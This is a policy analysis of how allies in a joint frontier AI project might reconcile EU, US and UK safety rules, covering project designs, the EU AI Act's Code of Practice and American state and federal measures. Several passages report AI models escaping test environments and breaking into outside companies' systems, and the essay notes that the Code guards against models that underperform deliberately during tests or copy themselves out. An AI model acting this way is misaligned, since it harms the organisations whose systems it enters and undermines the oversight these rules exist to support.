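# Harmonizing frontier AI safety requirements among allies with different regulatory regimes

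## What a shared frontier AI project is and why its safety rules are disputed

A shared frontier AI project is one in which allied governments jointly fund and oversee the development of the most capable AI models. Researchers have discussed the idea for several years, usually with the United States at the centre and European, Asian and Commonwealth partners contributing money, chips, electricity or staff. The likely partners regulate such models very differently. The European Union has binding rules enforced by fines. The United States has state laws and voluntary pledges to the federal government, and the United Kingdom tests models through a government institute but has no statute on them. If these governments built a model together, someone would have to decide whose safety rules it had to meet.

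The first reason for allies to build frontier AI together is cost. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, projected that the largest training runs possible by 2030 would need data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars, enough to make even the biggest companies stake their future on one investment. The United States also needs things its allies control, above all the Dutch and Taiwanese parts of the chip supply chain. Smaller allies have reason to join because none of them can match American or Chinese AI alone, which is the starting point of Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

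There is also a safety argument for a joint project. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note from Forethought, argues mainly that a project with a clear lead could pause for months at a dangerous point, and that several governments watching one another would make it harder for any one of them to seize control of the resulting AI. It acknowledges that a joint project would be more bureaucratic and that more participants could make secrets harder to keep.

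In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) map what international bodies could do against what each activity would achieve. They mark developing frontier AI as no help in harmonizing regulation, but find that setting safety standards and helping countries apply them does help. They worry that mismatched national rules could slow the spread of powerful systems, because developers may refuse to export them to countries with unsuitable rules. In a shared project, these mismatched rules would apply within a single organisation. The governments writing the rules would also be paying for the model, which gives each of them a reason to regulate it leniently.

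### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time, so a model that qualified in 2023 may not qualify in 2026. Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, and as Belfield points out, dangerous ones often come to light only after training or even after release. Governments that want to act earlier therefore use training compute as a proxy. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications in a training run. Developers know roughly how many operations a run will take before they start it.

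Proposals for shared projects set this threshold at very different levels. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, suggested 10²⁴ FLOP. Belfield described 10²⁶ as the emerging standard, and Forethought's draft treaty sets it at 10²⁷. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, twenty times the lowest threshold and a fiftieth of the highest.

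The proposals also differ on whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. Belfield expects it to rise so that it continues to cover only a handful of the largest systems. Hausenloy and colleagues note that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so they want the threshold to fall to keep it tied to a fixed level of danger. Partners that agree on a number today could therefore disagree about it in two years.

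Developers also have their own safety frameworks, which are written policies on which risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a danger level. Some companies call theirs a responsible scaling policy. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the organisation that built it, before or without any release. Internal deployment could matter more for a shared project than for a company with products to sell, since governments might keep their best model in-house for months, or permanently, and use it for research. A rule that takes effect only on release would not apply to the model until then, if ever.

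Harmonization means making the rules of several jurisdictions the same or compatible. Compatibility requires less, because two countries can keep different statutes as long as a developer can satisfy both with one set of tests.

### Four designs

The proposals differ in who would be a member, who would own the models, who would build them and where. Three would have governments run or direct the project. The fourth, open global investment, leaves development to private companies and is useful mainly as a contrast.

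| Design | Members | Owner | Developer | Site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI (2026) | Nine founders: United States, United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea. Others may buy in | The organisation itself | One or more companies under contract | Half the computing power in the United States, half in other founding states |
| US-led allied partnership (2024) | United States and allies such as the United Kingdom, France, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | States and companies invest jointly in the computing clusters; ownership of the models left open | AI companies as partners | United States |
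| MAGIC (2023) | Any state that signs the treaty | The consortium, with benefits for all members | Its own researchers | One secure site in a neutral country, for example Singapore |
| Open global investment (2025) | No member states; investors from anywhere, governments included | Shareholders | One or more private companies | A host state, in the main example the United States, with some data centres abroad |

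Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" is the most detailed proposal. It is modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that built a worldwide satellite network from the 1960s on. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The nine founders would be five countries that already share intelligence with one another and four that are essential to the chip industry. Two of them belong to the European Union, but the EU itself could join only later. Members would need the organisation's approval to train any AI above a set threshold. The United States would hold a narrow majority of the votes, but major decisions would require a larger share. Every founding government would have access to switches that shut the data centres down.

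The draft treaty's safety provisions are brief. It defines "safe" as meaning that the project has tested its models extensively to minimise the risk of losing control of them, and that the models cannot help rogue actors carry out catastrophic plans, such as making new bioweapons. Taken literally, the second condition is demanding because it depends on what a model can do, not on how carefully its developers behaved. The treaty defines "secure" separately, to cover theft and tampering. The only other safety provision is that "AI development will follow a responsible scaling policy", which a supermajority of the votes would approve later.

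The treaty would thus not settle who does the testing or what result halts a training run. It lists deploying a model as a major decision but does not define deployment, so it is unclear whether internal use counts. Forethought presents the text as work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong. There is also a reasonable argument for leaving the details open, since one of the note's stated aims is to avoid locking in major decisions early, and a testing standard from 2026 could be outdated by 2030. But members would then sign before knowing how strict the project will be.

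Belfield's US-led allied public-private partnership has a looser membership and a firmer hierarchy. Belfield compares it to the Joint Strike Fighter programme, in which allies helped pay for the American F-35 aircraft, a private contractor led the work, and a partner's access depended partly on its contribution. The partnership would include Taiwan because of its chip industry, whereas Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to improve the chances of Chinese participation. American security services would guard the clusters. Belfield thinks formal voting is unlikely. The United States would make decisions after notifying or consulting its partners, who could bargain before joining and object or leave afterwards.

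Belfield considers a project safe if it deploys no advanced AI until rigorous testing has shown that the AI is safe and will not cause catastrophic accidents. The first training run would also demonstrate strict practice, with risk assessments beforehand and tests before, during and after training. An international agency might oversee the project. Belfield ranks this design as safer but less feasible than a private or purely national project. These rankings are one author's judgement, and the safety ranking relies on the idea that several decision-makers restrain each other, which fits awkwardly with a structure in which one government decides. The partners would restrain Washington only to the extent that their money and chips are hard to replace and their threat to leave is believable.

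Hausenloy and colleagues propose the most far-reaching project, MAGIC, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other training above the threshold. The treaty would be open to every state, with the United States and China as possible sponsors, so this is a global project more than an allied one. Its safety rule is also the strictest of the four. Researchers would first build models no more capable than existing ones, prove them safe, and then expand slowly. If they could not prove safety, they would stop work until new evidence or a breakthrough arrived.

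Hausenloy and colleagues admit that the evidence for safer architectures is thin, and they do not say what would count as proof. They set a very high standard but leave aside whether the ban is politically feasible and what specific legislation would be needed to enforce it.

Under open global investment, one or more AI companies would sell shares widely to private investors and to foreign governments and their wealth funds, perhaps with a cap of around 20 per cent for any single country. Supporters think property law would protect foreign partners more reliably than a new institution created for the purpose, and that the present situation is already close to this model. The company would obey the law of the host state, the country where it is located, and that government could block a release or halt development until the company met its safety standards. Other governments would regulate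 the products sold in their own markets and vote their shares. However, the proposal does not specify what the host's rules should be, and a foreign government with a tenth of the shares would have little say in writing them.

The dispute over safety rules matters more under the two most centralised designs. Today a regulator can compare one company's weak safety framework with stronger ones elsewhere. Under MAGIC, or under Intelsat for AGI once it had its intended monopoly, the project's own standard would be the only one in use at the frontier, at least among members, so there would be no competing standard to help reveal its mistakes.

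### What governments have started

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the United States and its allies have begun a shared frontier project. The nearest thing is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. According to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement, it will be a non-profit research lab with more than €1 billion to start. Private partners, including the German technology company Schwarz Digits and the American chip designer AMD, have pledged €800 million of seed money over five years. The participating countries plan to add 100 million hours of computing on AI chips each year. The consortium that will carry out the initiative still needs approval, and Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with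 private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start of operations.

It is unclear whether EFAI will be a frontier project. Telecompaper describes a lab for frontier models, whereas the founding governments describe research "beyond large language models" that is too long-term for venture capital. Its public computing is modest, at a hundred million chip-hours a year, which equals about 11,400 chips running continuously. If the chips are Nvidia H100-class, that is roughly the size of the cluster Belfield assigned to the GPT-4 generation and about one-ninetieth the size of the one projected for the GPT-6 generation.

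European timetables for such projects have slipped before. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* described a plan by France, Germany and the European Commission, apparently EFAI's forerunner, that was due to launch in the first quarter of 2026. Its founders still had to get security measures and governance right, among other things. More importantly, all seven of EFAI's founding countries belong to the European Union and so share one AI law. EFAI can therefore start without facing the regulatory conflicts that a project with the United States, Britain or Japan would bring.

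Other governments have called for oversight of frontier AI without proposing to build any AI systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission had called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and for a possible international oversight body. In Ho and colleagues' terms, this is work on standards and compliance. A later shared project could adopt the resulting standard, or could have to reconcile it with other rules.

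Asking whose safety rules would apply to such a project involves two questions. The first is which national laws, treaty terms or contracts could bind it, given where it is located, who owns it and whether it ever releases a model. The second is how strict the resulting rules would be, and whether partners who start far apart would settle on the weakest version that any of them accepts. Answering one question does not answer the other. MAGIC, for example, sets the strictest condition but has no law to enforce it, while open global investment has a clear source of law, but the host state might not require much.

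## The European Union's binding rules for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of frontier models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) described these duties as the world's first binding requirements for model documentation, safety evaluations and systemic risk assessments. They cover any company whose model reaches the EU market, including American companies, so they already apply to most of the developers that a shared frontier project might hire.

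### Which models the rules cover

The Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and places its heaviest duties on those with systemic risk. *Article 55*, a page in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act, gives the legal definition of systemic risk. The risk must come specifically from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model.

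According to the law firm Steptoe, a model can enter this category in two ways. It qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that the AI Office also has discretion to exempt a model above the threshold.

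The definition is relative and moves with the frontier, but the compute threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. According to Prović, about 33 models were already above the threshold by July 2025. The experts who drafted the safety part of the Code of Practice had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face these duties at any one time. They warned that the threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, and urged the Commission to raise it or use measures of capability instead.

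A shared frontier project would exceed the threshold, since GPT-4 did so in 2023. The threshold also covers many models that are well behind the frontier. This is more of a problem for the regulator than for the project, because the regulator's staff have to divide their attention between those models and the few at the frontier.

### What Article 55 requires

Every provider of a general-purpose model, "provider" being the Act's word for whoever develops a model and places it on the market, must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must notify the Commission, and Article 55 adds four further duties:

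- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks it could cause
- keep track of serious incidents and report them
- protect the model and the facilities that house it against theft and attack

The Act does not specify which tests a provider should run or how much risk is acceptable. European standards bodies would normally fill in such details, but they can take years. The Commission therefore appointed independent experts to write the Code of Practice. More than 1,000 participants from companies, governments, universities and civil society commented on drafts, and the Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025.

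The Code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and a Safety and Security chapter for those whose models have systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can show compliance with the Act by following the Code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods offer. But the Code's stated objectives, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, include the caveat that following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so a signatory that did everything in the Code could still, in principle, be in breach of the Act.

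### The Safety and Security chapter, step by step

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text in full, together with a statement from the experts who chaired the drafting. The chapter contains ten commitments, in roughly the order a company would carry them out.

A signatory starts by writing a safety framework. The framework must say when in a model's life the company will run quick tests, which capability levels it treats as dangerous ("risk tiers"), and what precautions each tier requires. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. It sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework, and reviews the framework at least once a year after the model's release.

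The framework must also say whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to proceed with a model. If a company built a model under contract to several governments, as in Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", it would have to tell the AI Office what role those governments play in that decision.

**Identifying risks.** Signatories must always consider four risks:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents*, above all where a model makes such weapons much easier to develop or much more destructive.
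- *Loss of control*, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- *Cyber offence*, where a model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
- *Harmful manipulation*, where a model helps someone strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people making high-stakes decisions.

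Companies must also look for other systemic risks. The chapter's examples include concentration of power and threats to critical infrastructure, democratic processes and the environment. For each risk they identify, companies then develop scenarios of how the harm could occur.

**Evaluation.** The company next analyses each risk. It gathers background information, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Under the chapter, evaluators must draw out the model's full abilities with at least as much skill as the people who might misuse it, and must guard against a model that deliberately performs badly when it detects a test. They should have access, as appropriate, to a version with as few safeguards as possible. According to the chapter, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations.

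Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the whole process or the company searched early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. After release, the company must give independent researchers free access to the model, and it cannot normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

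To decide whether a model's risk is acceptable, the company compares its assessment results with its risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. It adds a safety margin because tests can underestimate a model and safeguards can fail. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

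However, the company sets the tiers itself. The Code requires it to justify them but does not fix a maximum level of risk, so two companies could follow every step and still make opposite decisions about equally dangerous models. The Code is much stricter about how a company reaches its decision than about the decision itself, whereas MAGIC demands proof of safety.

Safety mitigations must withstand attempts to defeat them, for instance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. The chapter gives examples of mitigations, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, and giving access to vetted users first, but it does not require any of them.

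**Security.** Each signatory defines the attackers it intends to keep out. At a minimum, these must include a non-state group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend, as well as insiders, including AI models that might copy themselves out of the company's systems. Signatories must also achieve a list of security objectives. The chapter suggests measures such as encrypting the model's parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model) and running models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments).

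The Code's minimum list of attackers that a company must plan for does not name foreign intelligence services, but the company must also plan for any other attackers it expects. A joint project of several governments would surely expect attacks from these services, so the partners would probably want to go well beyond the Code on security. The security commitment stops applying to any model less capable than one the public can already download.

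**The model report.** By the time a model goes on the market, the company must send the AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. The report includes the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each, and any available reports from outside evaluators. Companies generally update it every six months for their most capable models. They may redact it only where a national security law requires them to, which could allow extensive redaction if a project involves classified work.

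The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model's release. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends a shorter interim report straight away. The EU system therefore relies on notification and later supervision, and companies do not need a licence to release a frontier model in Europe.

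**Responsibility and incidents.** Signatories must also assign responsibility for risk within the company. The chapter suggests having an executive who monitors risk and does not also run research or products. When a model causes or contributes to a serious incident, the company must send a first report within two to fifteen days, depending on the type of harm, and later explain the chain of events and the root cause. Serious incidents include cyberattacks and thefts of model parameters, whether a person or the model itself is responsible. The final commitment requires companies to keep records and to publish summaries of their framework and model reports where this is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

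### Who signed

As of September 2026, the Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, and Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha from Europe. Euronews (2025) reported about 26 signatories at the start of August 2025, and it is not clear why the later list is shorter. Signatories can withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

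Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright. The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI supported AI safety but called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach.

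Meta did not sign any part of the Code, claiming that it restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", Euronews reported. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories either. Companies that do not sign must still comply with Article 55 and demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Prović expects these companies to face closer scrutiny.

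xAI's objections suggest that the safety chapter is the least controversial part of the Code among American developers, and a shared project could adopt that chapter without the copyright rules. Meta's refusal shows that a large American developer was willing to do without the legal certainty the Code offers.

### Enforcement powers and the 2026 delay

For the first year the AI Office could only ask for cooperation. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it taken off the market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

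These penalties work best against companies with large sales. An intergovernmental project that sold nothing would have no turnover, so its fine could not exceed €15 million, which is trivial compared with the cost of its data centres. Exclusion from the European market would not threaten a project that did not intend to sell there. The AI Office's most useful powers against such a project would be those to demand information and access, if the Act applied to it at all.

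In 2026 the EU postponed other parts of the Act through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The postponed rules cover "high-risk" AI systems, the Act's category for sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and were due to take effect in August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the date from which some organisations must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using these systems. For AI built into regulated products, the rules take effect in August 2028.

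The delay did not affect the timetable for frontier models. Providers' duties began in August 2025 and enforcement began in August 2026, both as originally scheduled. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* sets out this schedule, which also gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The EU kept these dates while relaxing others, which suggests that it regards the frontier rules as a priority and may also reflect that they cover far fewer companies.

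### The first inquiries

The AI Office began to use its powers within a month. In late August the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The questions covered safety, security and how the companies train their models. The certification company Nemko, drawing on a report by the news site Euractiv, says the Commission asked for evidence of measures to stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model, and asked what access the companies gave to outside evaluators.

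By then the AI Office also had specific incidents to look into. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic had found that its Claude model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a similar case that Google disclosed in September. During a cybersecurity test, a Gemini model guessed credentials that it treated as part of the exercise and entered the systems of three real companies.

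OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which summarised reporting by Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the scientific panel in October that the first requests under the Act covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

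In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk's newsletter, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has so far received a fine or any restriction on its models under the Act.

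The models were still being tested when the incidents occurred, and the Act exempts research activities, so some lawyers think it does not cover them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The Code's text supports the Commission to some extent. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it, and it calls for sandboxes around models, risk assessment during development, and reports of serious incidents at every stage of a model's life. But the Code is only a way of complying with the Act and cannot extend it to models the Act does not cover, so the argument over the exemption has to come first. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the inquiries as a test of whether the law covers models that escape a test environment. The answer will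 matter a great deal for a shared project that keeps its models in-house.

### Self-declaration and staffing

Some of the Act's strongest supporters doubt that the AI Office can check what companies tell it. In November 2026 three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote an open letter to EU leaders. As Uuk summarises it, they argued that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to check claims such as those about computing use and evaluation results. They also urged the Commission to be ready to go beyond requesting information and to evaluate models, fine providers and remove models from the market.

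The Code's text largely supports them. A company defines its own risk tiers, chooses its outside evaluators and decides how large a safety margin it needs. The AI Office sees the results and a handful of samples, and can ask for more. It can also test a model itself, but that takes people with rare skills.

The AI Office has few safety specialists. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. Before the new powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported for the news service Agence Europe that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. That is little more than one safety specialist for each company that received a request in August. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. They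 cited the British AI Security Institute as an example to follow, because it had recruited from the leading AI companies by hiring quickly and paying well above normal government salaries, even though it had no regulation to enforce.

Prović, an AI Office official writing in a personal capacity, also named technical capacity as the first challenge the office faced, and the political will to resist American pressure as the second.

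The Commission mainly replies that the law is strong enough. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports the EU's argument that the Act forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of massive fines or even bans. In July, Virkkunen called the Act the world's strongest framework for protection against the risks of advanced AI, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*. On staffing, the Commission points to its new power to compel companies to hand over information and give access to models, and to help from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

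Most of this concerns the AI Office's powers, whereas the critics are asking whether it has enough staff to use them. The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that its staff are willing to reject what companies send them. But it is easier to notice that an answer is incomplete than to discover that a complete-looking evaluation is wrong. Virkkunen also announced a call for proposals to expand the EU's capacity to evaluate models, especially in cybersecurity. The added capacity should be operational by 2027. Until then, the AI Office will have to rely mainly on tests that the companies run or commission.

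## The lighter regimes of the United States, the United Kingdom and other partners

The EU's AI Office can demand access to a frontier model and test it, but no AI statute in the United States or the United Kingdom gives a public authority that power. American developers are subject to one state law already in force and two more that start in January 2027. They have also made voluntary promises to the White House, and since June 2026 the federal government has intervened suddenly over particular models. British ministers rely on a testing institute that companies work with by choice.

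### The federal turn of 2025

In October 2023, US President Joe Biden issued an executive order requiring companies to tell the federal government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and to share the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new presidency. A president can cancel a predecessor's executive orders without Congress's approval.

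In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that countries would win the AI future by building, not by "hand-wringing about safety". According to *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, an analysis by the German Marshall Fund think tank, federal agencies soon changed their language too. In March NIST, the federal standards agency, told its partner scientists to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them. In June the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with the new task of evaluating and enhancing American innovation.

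The German Marshall Fund thinks Europeans overestimated the American retreat from AI safety. The administration dropped the word "safety" but kept some of the work. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs CAISI to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks, and the United States stayed in the international network of government testing bodies. The fund therefore advises European officials to approach Washington about catastrophic risk or cybersecurity and avoid the term "AI safety".

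In December 2025 Trump issued a new executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the ground that they interfere with interstate commerce or companies' freedom of speech. The order exempted state laws on child safety. Many legal experts expected court challenges to the order itself, since under the Constitution only Congress can override state law. Some observers feared that it would discourage states from legislating even if it failed in court. Even so, Illinois has since joined California and New York in adopting a law on frontier models.

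### What the states require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. According to METR's summary, the law targets events that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. It covers events caused by chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, by cyberattacks or serious crimes that an AI commits autonomously, or by loss of control.

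A company that meets both conditions must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report on the catastrophic risks it assessed and the results. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

SB 53, like the EU's Code of Practice, lets each company decide what its framework contains. The law then makes the framework's commitments enforceable, with a fine of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be about 0.2 per cent of that, and for the largest developers it would be negligible. The publicity might worry them more. The law also gives companies an incentive to promise little, because they can be fined for breaking any commitment they make.

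SB 53 covers some activity that a rule about releases would miss. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, normally every three months. A shared frontier project that kept its best model in-house would raise this kind of risk.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is nearly identical but calls for a more detailed framework and faster incident reports. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it.

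Illinois' SB 315 takes effect on the same day and adds an annual independent audit from 2028. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the findings. METR points out that the audit is procedural. It checks whether a company wrote a framework and followed it, but not whether its models are safe.

METR's summary of the three laws lists no requirement that a state approve a model before release. Illinois comes closest, since a large developer may not operate a frontier model there without a disclosure statement on file, but the penalty for doing so is only $1,000 a day.

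Support for such laws crosses party lines. Of the nine such state bills the German Marshall Fund counted, Democrats proposed four, Republicans proposed four, and one had sponsors from both parties. Republican-led Florida has instead gone to court, seeking to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

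### Voluntary review and sudden restrictions

Trump came close to adopting a much stricter federal system in May 2026. A draft executive order would have required a 90-day review of frontier models before release and given the government formal authority to evaluate them, according to the technology site The Next Web. Trump called off the signing on 21 May over concerns that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology".

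The version Trump signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, made the review voluntary. Under the order, titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, officials develop a classified test of how good AI models are at cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency then uses the test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this process authorises a mandatory licence.

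The designation depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify. CAISI could still test such a model if the developer agreed.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the order left out two of the administration's earlier priorities: a framework for overriding state AI laws and a possible national reporting standard. The firm also asked whether officials would use a voluntary review to extract concessions from companies.

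Within ten days the government showed that it could restrict a model without the review. On 12 June the Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The department cited an undisclosed national security concern, which later accounts described as a narrow jailbreak. It allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June.

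This account comes from a letter by five Democratic senators, quoted at length in the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The senators complained that the department had negotiated the outcome out of public view. The department acted under export-control law, which the June order's statement about licensing does not limit.

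The order to Anthropic also covered foreign employees inside the United States. In a shared project, a similar order could lock allied governments' researchers out of a model those governments had helped pay for.

OpenAI's case was less abrupt. On 26 June the company confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of government-vetted organisations. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, reported that OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration and said that such a process should not become the long-term default. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were deciding which companies could have early access to the latest models. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases.

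The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but has not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Critics on the left and right think it amounts to a licensing system. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. Based on the Fable and GPT-5.6 cases, the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had concluded in June that developers now needed government approval in practice.

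Those cases show that the government can stop a release and that companies give in to pressure, but while the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether every frontier model needs permission. Of the unknowns identified in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the most important for allies is whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

CAISI might have given this system a public technical basis. In August 2024, under its earlier name, it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release, but the centre has struggled since. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

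In April 2026 the centre appointed a director who lasted only days, and the successor resigned within months. By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear this could lead officials to soften findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

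By November the centre also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), although the name CAISI remains in use. An ally that wanted to rely on American test results would now find few recent ones.

### The September pledge

In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Its formal name is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

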